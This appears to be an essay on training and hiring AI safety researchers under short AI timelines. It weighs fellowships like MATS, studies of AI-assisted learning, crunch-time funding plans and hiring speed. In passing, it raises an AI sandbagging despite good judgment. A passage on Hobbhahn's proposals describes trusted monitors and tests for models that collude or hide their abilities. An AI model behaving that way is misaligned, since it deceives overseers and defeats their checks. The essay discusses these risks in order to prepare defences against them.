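MATS Research sorts researchers into Iterators, who quickly test ideas within an existing agenda, Connectors, who create new lines of research, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and help the field grow. Technical organizations mostly want Iterators now, but most expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experiments. John Teichman, who did the interviews, told a reader that AI companies still want Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace their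 skills in a few years. The companies are therefore looking for Iterators who also have exceptional taste.

The skills most likely to get beginners a first job are the ones employers expect to stop needing soon afterwards, and employers say the skills they will want later are the hardest to teach. Making a method work in a released model without making the model worse at anything else takes senior engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. Companies mostly give this work to their own engineers, and outsiders can't study it.

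The interviews have serious limits. One person conducted and analyzed all of them, MATS Research chose the organizations, and the published account rarely gives the number of people who held a view. It includes fewer interviews about governance. The interviewees described what would help their own organizations, which may not be what the whole field needs. Their forecasts are also untested. A reader asked how well the previous edition, from 2024, had held up, and Teichman said that nobody had formally checked, though his impression was that it had the direction right. The interviewees gave their two-to-five-year estimate before the automated research trials of 2026, so some might now expect the change sooner.

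### If nobody hires juniors, who becomes senior?

Training a junior takes senior people's time, and the junior may then leave for another employer. Each organization would rather hire people others have trained, but if they all do this, nobody trains anyone. AI makes this worse because it "collapses traditional novice tasks", in the words of *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a paper on teaching software engineering now that AI agents write code.

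Hiring fewer juniors reduces the number of senior people only years later. If it takes five years to become senior and organizations stop hiring juniors at the start of 2027, the shortage of seniors would begin in 2032. It would not matter if AI needs no human supervisors by 2030, or if the outcome is already settled by then, so people with the shortest timelines have the least reason to worry about succession. For those who expect people to be supervising AI well into the 2030s, the shortage is one of the best arguments for training beginners now, and the argument would be stronger if AI companies agreed to a long slowdown.

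The shortage could come sooner if AI's output grows so quickly that the field needs many more supervisors than it has. Experienced people from nearby fields might be ready in time to help, but people who start with no background in 2027 wouldn't be.

### Whether beginners who rely on AI learn less

Even if organizations keep hiring juniors, those juniors will learn the job with AI available. Several controlled studies have tested how this affects learning, usually by letting some people practice with AI and then testing everyone without it.

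The most cited study, by Bastani and colleagues, gave Turkish high school students GPT-4 while they practiced math. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that they did 48% better than students without AI in practice but 17% worse on the later exam. A version that held back direct answers removed most of the harm, but students who used it didn't do significantly better on the exam than students without AI, according to *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026).

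Shen and Tamkin's trial, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is closer to a research trainee's situation because it tested professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, those with AI finished in about 16 minutes, compared with 24 for those who worked alone. In a later test, 41% of the students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

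How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. Contractor and Reyes, also covered in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. The gains went mostly to people who asked for explanations. Those who had the AI write for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. A set of trials with 1,222 people found overall harm, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people in these studies chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

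*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement. The study found no such pattern among users linked to the teams at two elite international contests that do not allow AI. The study is observational, so something other than AI may explain the difference. Still, it supports the idea that two people can hand in the same AI-assisted work after learning very different amounts. A fellowship that judges people only by their papers could miss that difference.

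People supervising AI systems that do research mainly need to be good at checking, and hardly anyone has tested that skill directly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which people judged claims with AI help over several weeks. They did better while they had the help, but over the weeks their judgments before getting help didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell.

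A test without AI is close to the right one for people who will supervise AI, even if their jobs will always provide it, because their judgment matters most when the AI is wrong. The larger weakness of these studies is that they mostly measure school subjects, coding exercises and puzzles over minutes or weeks. None of them followed trainee researchers for years, so they can't show that AI stops people from developing research taste. They still give trainees a good reason to make their own predictions and do some of the analysis themselves before asking an agent.

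### Doubts about the need for more people

AI may acquire research taste too, perhaps before a new trainee does, though the evidence so far is thin. A beginner who needs five years to develop good judgment is betting that AI will take longer than that, or that its judgment will remain hard to trust. The second seems more likely, because an AI with excellent taste could still sandbag, and someone would have to establish that it wasn't. However, if researchers find checking methods that work on problems with known answers, they may trust those methods on new problems without reading each result. Most of the valuable work left for people would then be designing and testing the methods, which only a few would do.

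The few hundred experienced people already in the field may also be enough. The arithmetic above partly supports this, but they also run organizations, mentor others and do research, so they can't all spend 1,000 hours a year checking. Like any small group, they share biases and would tend to miss the same errors.

They may also get worse at the job as they rely on AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that after hospitals introduced AI that helps doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies, the doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. The figures compare the same clinics before and after, so other changes could explain the drop. These are all reasons to add experienced people from other fields, which is faster than training beginners.

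Later trainees may learn faster, because AI tutors are improving. In a Berlin trial, 334 university students studied microeconomics from a textbook, some with an AI tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that unrestricted access to the tutor raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations on an exam taken without AI. The paper also covers a trial of 275 coding students in which neither of two AI tools improved learning. A meta-analysis of 19 studies found a positive average effect on academic performance, but results varied widely between studies.

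Better-designed AI tools may help people learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested an AI learning environment where people write, run and debug code and are never given the full solution. In a trial with 54 people, it taught more than an ordinary chatbot. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the environment works better than studying without AI.

If good tutors arrive in two years and halve the time it takes to become a senior researcher, from five years to two and a half, someone who waits for them will finish four and a half years from now. Someone who starts now will have three years of ordinary training left when the tutors arrive, do them in one and a half, and finish a year earlier. Better tutors shorten the delay caused by waiting, but they don't by themselves make waiting better than starting now, because people who have already started can use them too.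 Research taste may also be harder to speed up than microeconomics, since it seems to depend on seeing how one's own projects turn out. AI that runs experiments quickly could help with that, but nobody has shown it yet.

### A worked example of residual value

No study has measured the residual value of alignment researchers, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose training takes two years and people can affect the outcome for the next ten years. Suppose also that a trained researcher does one unit of research a year before the deadline and a fraction of that each year afterwards. If the deadline is four years away, they work for two years before it and six after.

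| Deadline, in years from now | Residual value 0 | Residual value 0.2 | Residual value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.4 | 8 |

Suppose also that training takes three units from the field, counting the mentor's time, the money and what the trainee would otherwise have done. With a deadline four years away, training loses one unit if the residual value is 0, breaks even at about 0.17, and gains five units at 1. With a deadline two years away, it breaks even at almost 0.4. With a deadline eight years away, it is a net gain even if the residual value is 0.

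If the residual value is 1, the deadline makes no difference, and only how long people can still affect the outcome matters. If that is five years instead of ten, the person whose deadline is four years away gets at most three units and only breaks even. Even if it is ten years, their usefulness may end sooner. If the residual value is 1 for two years and then drops to zero because the AI's arguments have become too hard to follow, the total for the four-year deadline is four units.

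Someone trained only to run experiments probably has a residual value near 0. Someone who can tell which research programs to trust might be near 1, or above it if directing many agents lets them achieve more than they did alone. An average of 0.2 could mean that every trainee remains useful for one day a week, or that one in five becomes a very good supervisor and the other four contribute nothing after the deadline.

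For a funder paying for a hundred people, both cases yield 320 units for a cost of 300. But in the second case twenty people provide half of the total, so choosing and developing those twenty matters much more than adding to the hundred. An individual trainee faces something closer to a gamble, because eight units are worth the cost and two are not, and most beginners can't yet tell which they would get.

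## What waiting gains and loses

A funder who doesn't pay for training this year still has the money next year, when it may buy more research. People argued about this kind of choice long before AI could do any research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord compared early and late work on dangers that might be decades away. He expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years after he wrote, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate of the year by which there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among the leading AI researchers in the survey was 2050.

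### Reasons to work early or late

Ord's main reason for doing the work later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

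The discount is probably smaller now, because researchers can study deception and reward hacking in existing models instead of guessing what a dangerous system might be like. But one of his reasons has become stronger. He warned that better tools might later make the same work easier, and cheap AI agents are such a tool.

His other four considerations favor working early. Course setting means noticing that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which wastes less work the sooner it happens. Automated research probably makes this more important, since a badly chosen goal could misdirect thousands of agents instead of a few hundred people. Although agent hours are cheap, the months that pass before someone notices the mistake may be unrecoverable.

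Self-improvement includes training, better organization and gaining political influence. A university degree is worth more early in a career because the graduate has longer to use it. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. Skill at running experiments may no longer meet that condition, because AI is taking over that work. Skill at judging research might still meet it while AI's conclusions need human judgment.

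Growth means using labor now to get more labor later. Money in the bank might buy twice as much labor after two or three decades, but Ord put more weight on movement building, where he thought one early hour could very well produce a hundred later ones. But if agents can do those hundred hours of work just as well, a funder could buy the work for about $400, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid in model fees. Movement building is still worth what Ord claimed if it brings in people who can do what agents can't. Ord also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

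The last consideration, serial depth, applies to work that has to happen in stages. Builders can't start the second story of a skyscraper before the first is standing, no matter how many of them there are. Ord was least certain about this consideration, since his examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. AI can shorten each stage but can't always remove the order. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at Coefficient Giving, explained why in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. If a hard theoretical problem takes four insights, a hundred AIs working in parallel might find the first one quickly, but they would still have to find the other three one after another.

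Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth early on, and more research on specific risks later. He thought the right early work could be worth ten times as much as the same work done at another time. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the field academic credibility or attracts people to it. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to gathering money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

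People with short timelines would now be near the end of that sequence. But AI may take over much of the technical work at about the time Ord expected people to turn to it, and course setting, which he put early, could be one of the last things people still do. This favors training people to help choose the direction of research over training people to run experiments, though the first kind of training takes longer.

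### Leaving the work to crunch time

Some people in the field think that most useful safety work will happen at crunch time, the last period before highly capable AI, and that today's research hardly matters. They expect AI to do far more research in those months than people have ever done, on systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If they are right, money that could train beginners now would do more good if it were spent later on computing power.

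Cotra makes a strong case for moving money in this direction. More than 80% of her employer's grant money was paying salaries, and she thought that within a few years most of it might go to AI companies' model fees or to renting chips. That could mean having billions of dollars ready to spend very quickly. The plan requires a period, by default at least six months to a year, when AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable, and people have to notice that period approaching. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, nobody would have time to spend the money.

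The order in which AI gains abilities matters too. AI might become excellent at improving AI while staying poor at everything else, including safety research. Cotra hopes people could then use that skill to fill in the missing abilities. She thinks the AI companies' own version of the plan would most likely fail because they wouldn't redirect enough labor to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

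She also said people absolutely shouldn't wait until crunch time to start. She wants them to begin with the work AI will be worst at later, especially work that takes years whatever tools people have, such as stockpiling protective equipment and getting governments used to the idea of a treaty. *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021) also assumes that most alignment work will happen in the last few years, and concludes that the job until then is to equip the people who will do it.

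In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes rejects the argument that resources should be saved for later researchers. He agrees that they will know more about how dangerous AI works, but says they will also be in a hurry because someone less careful may be about to release a similar system. He expects conceptual research to take years however many people do it, and says that convincing others of its results may take years more. Seeing a failure in a real system doesn't guarantee that researchers can fix it. They might discover that the whole approach is wrong when nobody has time to start again.

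Byrnes made these points before AI agents could do much research. Agents weaken his point about labor, because a company can start 10,000 copies of an agent without interviewing candidates. They do less to weaken his points about persuading people or rebuilding a system from scratch.

### Whether early work adds or multiplies

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that the crunch-time view depends on a hidden assumption that human and AI research simply add together. In this additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and if AI does a huge share of it, what people do now hardly matters. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct AI researchers the way a professor directs graduate students, and how much the AI achieves depends on how well those people understand the subject. He guesses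 that understanding people build now would then be worth ten times as much at crunch time.

Suppose a field of 300 people does one unit of research a year without AI, and AI later does 100 units. If the field spends next year on ordinary research, the total rises from 100 units to 101, or 1%. If it spends the year improving its agenda instead, and this makes AI's research 10% more useful, the total rises to the equivalent of 110. Improving the agenda is the better use of the year as long as it makes AI's research more than 1% more useful.

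This result depends on the 100 units arriving in time. If there is only a 5% chance that they do, and AI otherwise adds almost nothing, the better agenda is worth half a unit on average, half as much as ordinary research. The result also depends on AI not finding the better agenda itself. If AI would have found it after 20 units of work, having people find it first improves only those 20 units and adds two.

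By the same arithmetic, training 30 more people in the additive model would add a tenth of a unit for each year they worked. In the multiplicative model, bringing the existing 300 to 330 would add 10 units if the number of people directing AI limits its useful output. The larger figure depends on two generous assumptions, that beginners become as good as the people already in the field and that nothing else, such as computing power, limits output.

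A reader who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel in 2025 doubted that human supervision would be the limit for long. He expected it to be a bigger obstacle that companies couldn't safely use their strongest models. He therefore preferred work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI whose work people can't fully check), because it would help with everyone's research problems. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can scientifically measure the risk of using a model, so nobody could show that such methods had reduced it, and that learning to measure it would take fundamental research. The reader thought it would be enough if a safety team was equally worried about two plans.

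Both want people to do research before crunch time, but they disagree about which research. Another comment offers a reasonable way to choose, which is to work on whatever makes it safe to use AI researchers, on problems where AI will be slow to help (such as conceptual questions and policy), and on problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can handle.

One commenter says he gets value from language models only on subjects he almost understands already, because otherwise he can't tell a good answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually come first. If the same is true of research, a person who directs many agents without understanding the field could do harm, which is one reason not to rush beginners into supervising them.

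### Hobbhahn's plans for spending on AI labor

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants far more spending on automated safety research, and soon. But most of what he proposes is work for people to do before AI labor is good enough or cheap enough.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) distinguishes pipeline automation, where AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, where AI also comes up with the ideas. It holds that people could automate many pipelines right away, but is much more skeptical about research automation with the models of the time.

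One of his examples is a trusted monitor, a model that developers rely on to watch another model. Before a new model comes out, the team builds tests for whether it colludes with other models or hides its abilities, and sets up the safety procedures the model will run. Once the model is out, the team runs the tests and, if it passes, puts it to work immediately. A team that starts building the tests only after the release loses the months it takes to build them. A commenter who was raising money for similar work thought the infrastructure could take more than two years to set up.

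Hobbhahn expects AI as capable as top researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worth doing, because a head start of a few months or years would let each generation of AI help make the next one safer. He also suggests that in fields where experiments are easy to run in parallel, researchers might spend a meaningful part of their time writing research proposals for AI to carry out later, along with measures of success that are hard to game. Both tasks need people who can frame a question precisely, and David Africa thought most of his institute's projects were stuck at that step.

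Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable gain in safety. His later post, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, proposes a way to look for one:

| Stage | Grant | Computing and scaling the pipeline | Staff and other costs | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5M for one year | $3M | $2M | More spending brings more safety, on a measure agreed in advance |
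| 2 | $14M | $10M | $4M | The trend continues with little or no slowdown |
| 3 | $108M | $100M | $8M | Results good enough for AI companies to adopt, or for spending up to $1 billion |

The amounts are examples. One possible measure is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned concepts that researchers find inside models, as judged by a human expert. The second and third grants might be only a few months apart, but both depend on a team having spent the first year getting a pipeline to work. A funder that keeps all its money until agents are cheap will have no such team to give the $108 million to.

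The plan doesn't need many people, though. About 89% of the $127 million goes to running and scaling the pipelines, and Hobbhahn thinks the best people to lead such projects may be experienced entrepreneurs. The plan therefore gives good reason to prepare now but much less reason to train hundreds of beginners.

Hobbhahn accepts that teams might raise their scores without improving safety, and says a funder should then probably stop that program. One commenter pointed out that $100 million is a sizable share of all the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, so a good score would have to mean solving a sizable share of the problem. Another worried that each organization would pursue its own measure in isolation. Hobbhahn has a stake in these grants because Apollo is building a monitoring product, and he calls monitoring one of the most obvious candidates for funding. He is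 much less sure how a grant would work for conceptual research, and he found models far worse at it than their coding ability would suggest.

### What the money buys later

The clearest gain from waiting is that the same AI ability gets cheaper, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, math and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On hard science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

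Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. After he adjusted list prices for the models' capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, entirely because better models came out at similar prices. It didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. His data don't establish any decline in the price per completed task. These findings don't contradict Epoch's result, which Zhu says his data can't test. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch's lowest-cost frontier, and he had to apply a single measurement of each model's token use to every earlier month.

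The estimates also measure different things. Epoch and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest models at a given performance level, while Zhu tracks the whole market. A funder buying agent time can switch to cheaper models, so its prices would probably fall at a rate closer to the faster estimates, at least for tasks that resemble the tests.

The difference matters a great deal over two years. At $4 an hour in model fees, $100,000 buys 25,000 agent hours today. If the price of an equally capable agent follows each trend, the same money buys this much two years later:

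| Yearly fall in price | Source of the trend | Agent hours for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zhu, January–July 2026 | 25,000 |
| 40% | Zhu, whole period | about 70,000 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 625,000 |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 2.5 million |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI | 4.2 million |

These hours come from an agent no better than today's. A funder that always wants the best model may pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on the same tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Ord raised a related worry in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) summarizes as the cost in dollars possibly growing even faster than the length of task that agents can complete.

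Redwood Research disputes this. It found that the cost of AI's successes hasn't risen relative to what people would charge for the same tasks, and that progress slows very little if companies cap spending at a fraction of the human cost. It notes, though, that the long tasks agents complete may be the ones that are cheap. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) argues that even if new abilities start out expensive, the cost of reaching any given ability falls quickly, so the expense may not last.

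I think the falling price per token is a good reason to put off buying work that agents can already do, such as searching for a training method when there is a score to improve, but it helps little with work they can't do yet. METR looked at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated very roughly that people spend 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% speedup. METR let six AI models try, with up to $10,000 of computing power. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

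### Freedom to change course

Ord thought the difficulty of predicting what will be needed affects money and influence less than specialist work, because money can go to whatever turns out to matter. A funder that waits a year will also know more about which research AI can do and how fast its abilities are growing. For example, a funder that had paid at the start of 2025 for a long course in writing research code by hand would have regretted it within a year.

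This freedom is valuable only if the funder uses it in time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, imagined a foundation hesitating for a long time because it feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. She agreed, and added that ordinary procedures would get in the way. At her foundation, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and then had to persuade up to four levels of managers, a process poorly suited to deciding on a billion dollars. One solution is to set the conditions for spending in advance, as Hobbhahn's grants do. Cotra also suggests tracking what share of a foundation's money already goes to AI labor, and whether that share is rising as AI improves.

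### What waiting gives up

The easiest loss to calculate is the field's growth. A field of 300 people that grows 20% a year has 432 people after two years. If it doesn't grow during those two years, it ends up 31% smaller than it would have been, and the gap stays at 31% even if growth then resumes at the old rate. In the additive example, the missing people would have contributed less than half a unit a year, compared with 100 from AI. In the multiplicative example, their absence could reduce what AI produces by almost a third, but only if they would have been as good as everyone else, and most people aren't after two years in the field.

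Hiring faster later may not make up for waiting. Byrnes points out that organizations can't hire a huge number of people quickly without taking some who know less or need a lot of training. People who learn about the field now make later hiring easier. A sudden intake would also need more mentors than a steady one, and mentors are already in short supply.

A commenter on *How do we prepare for final crunch time* expected people in similar fields to switch to AI safety in a crisis, as BioNTech switched to a COVID-19 vaccine. But BioNTech had been working on the underlying technology for more than a decade. The example suggests that such people can help quickly only if somebody has paid to develop their expertise long before the crisis.

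Building networks and trust also takes years. Hobbhahn says that changing an organization's culture typically takes months or years, and that getting a company to set aside scarce computing power for safety requires a lot of internal preparation. Someone who enters the field as crunch time begins, without having worked with anyone in it, may know what a company should do but have nobody there who will listen.

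Finally, a funder that plans to buy AI labor depends on the companies that sell it. Cotra warns that a company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best model for itself, or sell access at an enormous price because it would rather use the computing power to build the next model. She expects the start of crunch time to be fairly competitive, with the leading companies about a month apart, but is very unsure about what happens after that. Access is already limited in some cases. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model.

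Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly solve this problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026 on a ranking based on users' preferences, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The gap between a company's secret model and anything an outsider can use may be larger. A funder can protect itself against high prices by buying shares in companies such as Nvidia, since the shares would probably rise with the price of computing power. It could also buy chips, rent them out and take them back at crunch time, though Cotra notes that it would still have to negotiate for the latest models to run on them. Trained people can't replace a model that nobody will sell, but they can still work with weaker models, and some of these people will be inside the AI companies.

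### Kidd's case for more researchers under short timelines

Ryan Kidd of MATS Research draws almost the opposite conclusion from short timelines. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo of discussion points, he argues that if time is short, existing teams may be unable to work through the necessary steps one after another, so the field should pursue more lines of research at once, preferably ones that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. He thinks organizations lose focus when they outgrow their research managers, so he wants more small organizations rather than larger ones.

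This requires research leads, who can run their own agendas. Kidd says that Redwood Research shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after a long hiring freeze, took on five people as soon as one new lead joined. Engineers and other contributors are easier to find. Courses can train many of them with ordinary machine-learning tutors, while leads need close mentoring from experienced researchers and a group of peers who criticize their ideas.

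AI has since strengthened one half of this argument and weakened the other. Agents can now do much of what Kidd's contributors did, so a lead can try more ideas with fewer people, and a shortage of good leads would hold the field back even more. Agents can also pursue many lines of research in parallel without new people. But if they all run on the same model, they share its errors, which defeats the purpose of spreading the field's bets. Leads who disagree about what the problem is would spread those bets better.

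The memo doesn't estimate how long a beginner takes to become a lead. If it takes five years, most people who start now will finish too late under the same short timelines that make new leads urgent. Kidd's argument is much more persuasive for people within a year of leading their own research, including experienced scientists from other fields, than for someone taking their first course.

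## Fellowships and hiring when time may be short

Fellowships seem to be the usual way into AI safety research, so for most funders and organizations, choosing between training people and waiting means deciding how many fellowships to fund and whom to hire afterwards.

### How a fellowship works

MATS Research runs one of the largest fellowships, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London working full-time on a research project. According to MATS, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and more by message. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who keeps the project moving.

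Mentors differ in how much of a project they decide. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some of them before saying which they prefer. Whoever pitched a project then makes the main decisions on it. Other mentors give fellows a short list of ideas or let them propose their own. Fellows usually write a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

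Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS judges them on their mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of their plan and presentation. MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer program that about 75% of fellows go on to the extension. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of all the time that fellows spend at MATS, so a "12-week fellowship" usually lasts most of a year or longer.

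Applications for the Winter 2027 program closed on September 6, 2026. The program runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and a 12-month extension would end in late April 2028, nearly 20 months after applications closed. Fellows do real research for much of that time, so the training lag is shorter than 20 months. But a fellow who only becomes independent at the end of the extension would have about four months left before a deadline two years after they applied.

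MATS went from two cohorts a year to three in 2026, which cuts rejected applicants' wait for the next round from about six months to about four. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

### The terms for Autumn 2026 and Winter 2027

| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $15,000 in total | $5,000 a month | $6,400 a month |
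| Compute, technical research | $12,000 in total | $8,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month |
| Compute, other research | $12,000 in total | $8,000 a month | Up to $8,000 a month |

The summer computing budget is about $4,000 a month, so the maximum for a technical fellow has doubled twice in three cohorts. The stipend rose 28% over the same period. MATS also paid for housing, meals and travel in all three programs.

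MATS gives no reason for the latest increase, so any explanation is a guess. Fellows may be running more experiments through AI agents, which cost money by the hour. MATS may also want to match Anthropic, whose fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the MATS website lists $24,000 of compute for the winter, which is three months at the old rate. The $16,000 is probably a ceiling that only some technical fellows will reach.

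If AI agents are the reason MATS is raising its spending on machine labor much faster than its stipends, then it is already doing a little of what advocates of waiting recommend, though it still pays a person to decide what the machines should do.

### What alumni go on to do

MATS reports that 75% of people who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10% of its alumni have co-founded a safety startup. A few months earlier, it reported 80% for people who finished before 2025. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't show that the program is getting worse. Jobs could also be harder to find now.

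Neither figure shows what these people would have done otherwise. The summer 2026 program made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's data. Anyone selected from that pool has a good chance of finding another way into the field. "Working in AI safety" can also include work a donor might not expect. In 2024, MATS listed three alumni who were working on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model.

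*Where do MATS alumni go?*, from the same unsigned project, covers a survey MATS sent out in 2025. Among respondents, 36% of those from the latest two cohorts had published something since the program, against 73% of those from the two cohorts before them. The earlier pair had finished only about half a year before the survey, so many fellows seem to publish a paper fairly quickly. But a paper written with a mentor doesn't show that someone can work independently, so this is weak evidence about the training lag. The groups also have only about 30 people each, and successful alumni are more likely to answer. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people). Other common answers were a stronger résumé (30), connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). These three help someone get hired without making them a better researcher, so part of what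 a funder pays for is a signal to employers.

### How many fellows there are

A spring 2026 review of the field's talent constraints projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. Many programs accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would make up only about a sixth of the total, so MATS's results are weak evidence about the typical fellowship, which is probably less prestigious and may be shorter or remote.

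The evidence on how many fellows stay in the field is weak. In the best attempt to measure it, a researcher used AI tools to look up about 650 current and former fellows of nine programs and found that around 80% were working in AI safety. The researcher had no formal definition of AI safety work and said to treat the result as a rough indication. About 4.5% were at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams. 11% had done a second fellowship, and at ERA, one of the programs, it was 20%. For those people, the training lag is at least two fellowships plus the gap between them.

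If 80% of this year's fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, and there is no recent estimate of its size before that. Advertised jobs don't seem to match this influx. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers the public job listings of eight AI safety organizations, classifies 6% of openings as accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% have explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and leaves out unadvertised jobs. Still, it isn't obvious that a program adding another hundred beginners would relieve a shortage.

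Several fellowships had thousands of applicants and still took fewer people than they had room for. Either hardly anyone met the standard or, as is quite possible, the programs are poor at spotting those who did. *MATS fellow selection* found that, across three MATS cohorts, what applicants submitted explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in how mentors later rated them. Scores on a standard coding test helped to predict who got in but not how well they did once there. Some of this weak prediction is a statistical effect, since only people who were admitted have ratings to compare, but the application materials are still a poor basis for rejecting 97 people out of 100.

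### What slow hiring costs

In 2026, two people who study hiring in AI safety interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience in areas such as law, policy, technology and operations. One organization had received 670 applications for a special-projects job. A hiring manager said that each round usually produced at least 20 applicants who looked qualified to advance. Yet jobs stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person.

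One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. Another candidate reached the last interview and found that the interviewer hadn't seen their earlier work. These individual accounts come mostly from people who had responded to an earlier article about obstacles to getting hired, so their experiences were probably worse than average.

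If the deadline is exactly two years away, and a new employee needs a month to leave their old job and three months to learn the new one, an eight-month hiring process leaves 12 months of useful work and a two-month process leaves 18. The slow process therefore has to find someone 1.5 times as productive to match the fast one. If the deadline is uncertain, with a median of two years and the simple curve used earlier for training routes, the figure is about 1.2. With a median of 12 years it is 1.03, which careful selection could easily achieve.

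The argument for hiring slowly is that a bad hire does harm. Suppose 10% of hires fail after the slow process and 25% after the fast one, and that a failed hire produces nothing and wastes three months of a supervisor's time. With a fixed two-year deadline, the fast process gives the organization an average of 12.75 useful months per hire, and the slow one 10.5. The fast process does worse only if more than about 36% of its hires fail. Over ten years, the same assumptions favor the slow process, by 97 months to 85, although an organization with that much time could also replace failed hires.

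Organizations that expect AI to overtake researchers within a few years should therefore hire quickly, but many seem to hire slowly. Rejected applicants also lose time. If one in ten of those 670 applicants spent four hours on the application, that comes to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, almost all of it by people who were rejected. Seven of the 18 professionals said they had reached a point where they couldn't justify carrying on.

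One remedy from the technology industry is to make an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement, instead of finishing the round to see whether someone better turns up. This only works if the organization has written down its requirements, and several interviewees doubted that it had. A recruiter described having to screen people for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either.

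### Juniors or experienced people

Experienced people are the safer choice if time is short, because they can start with less supervision and are more likely to be useful for checking AI's research after the deadline. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they mainly lacked people who can own and lead work independently, and in the MATS interviews of late 2025, employers expected to need fewer juniors.

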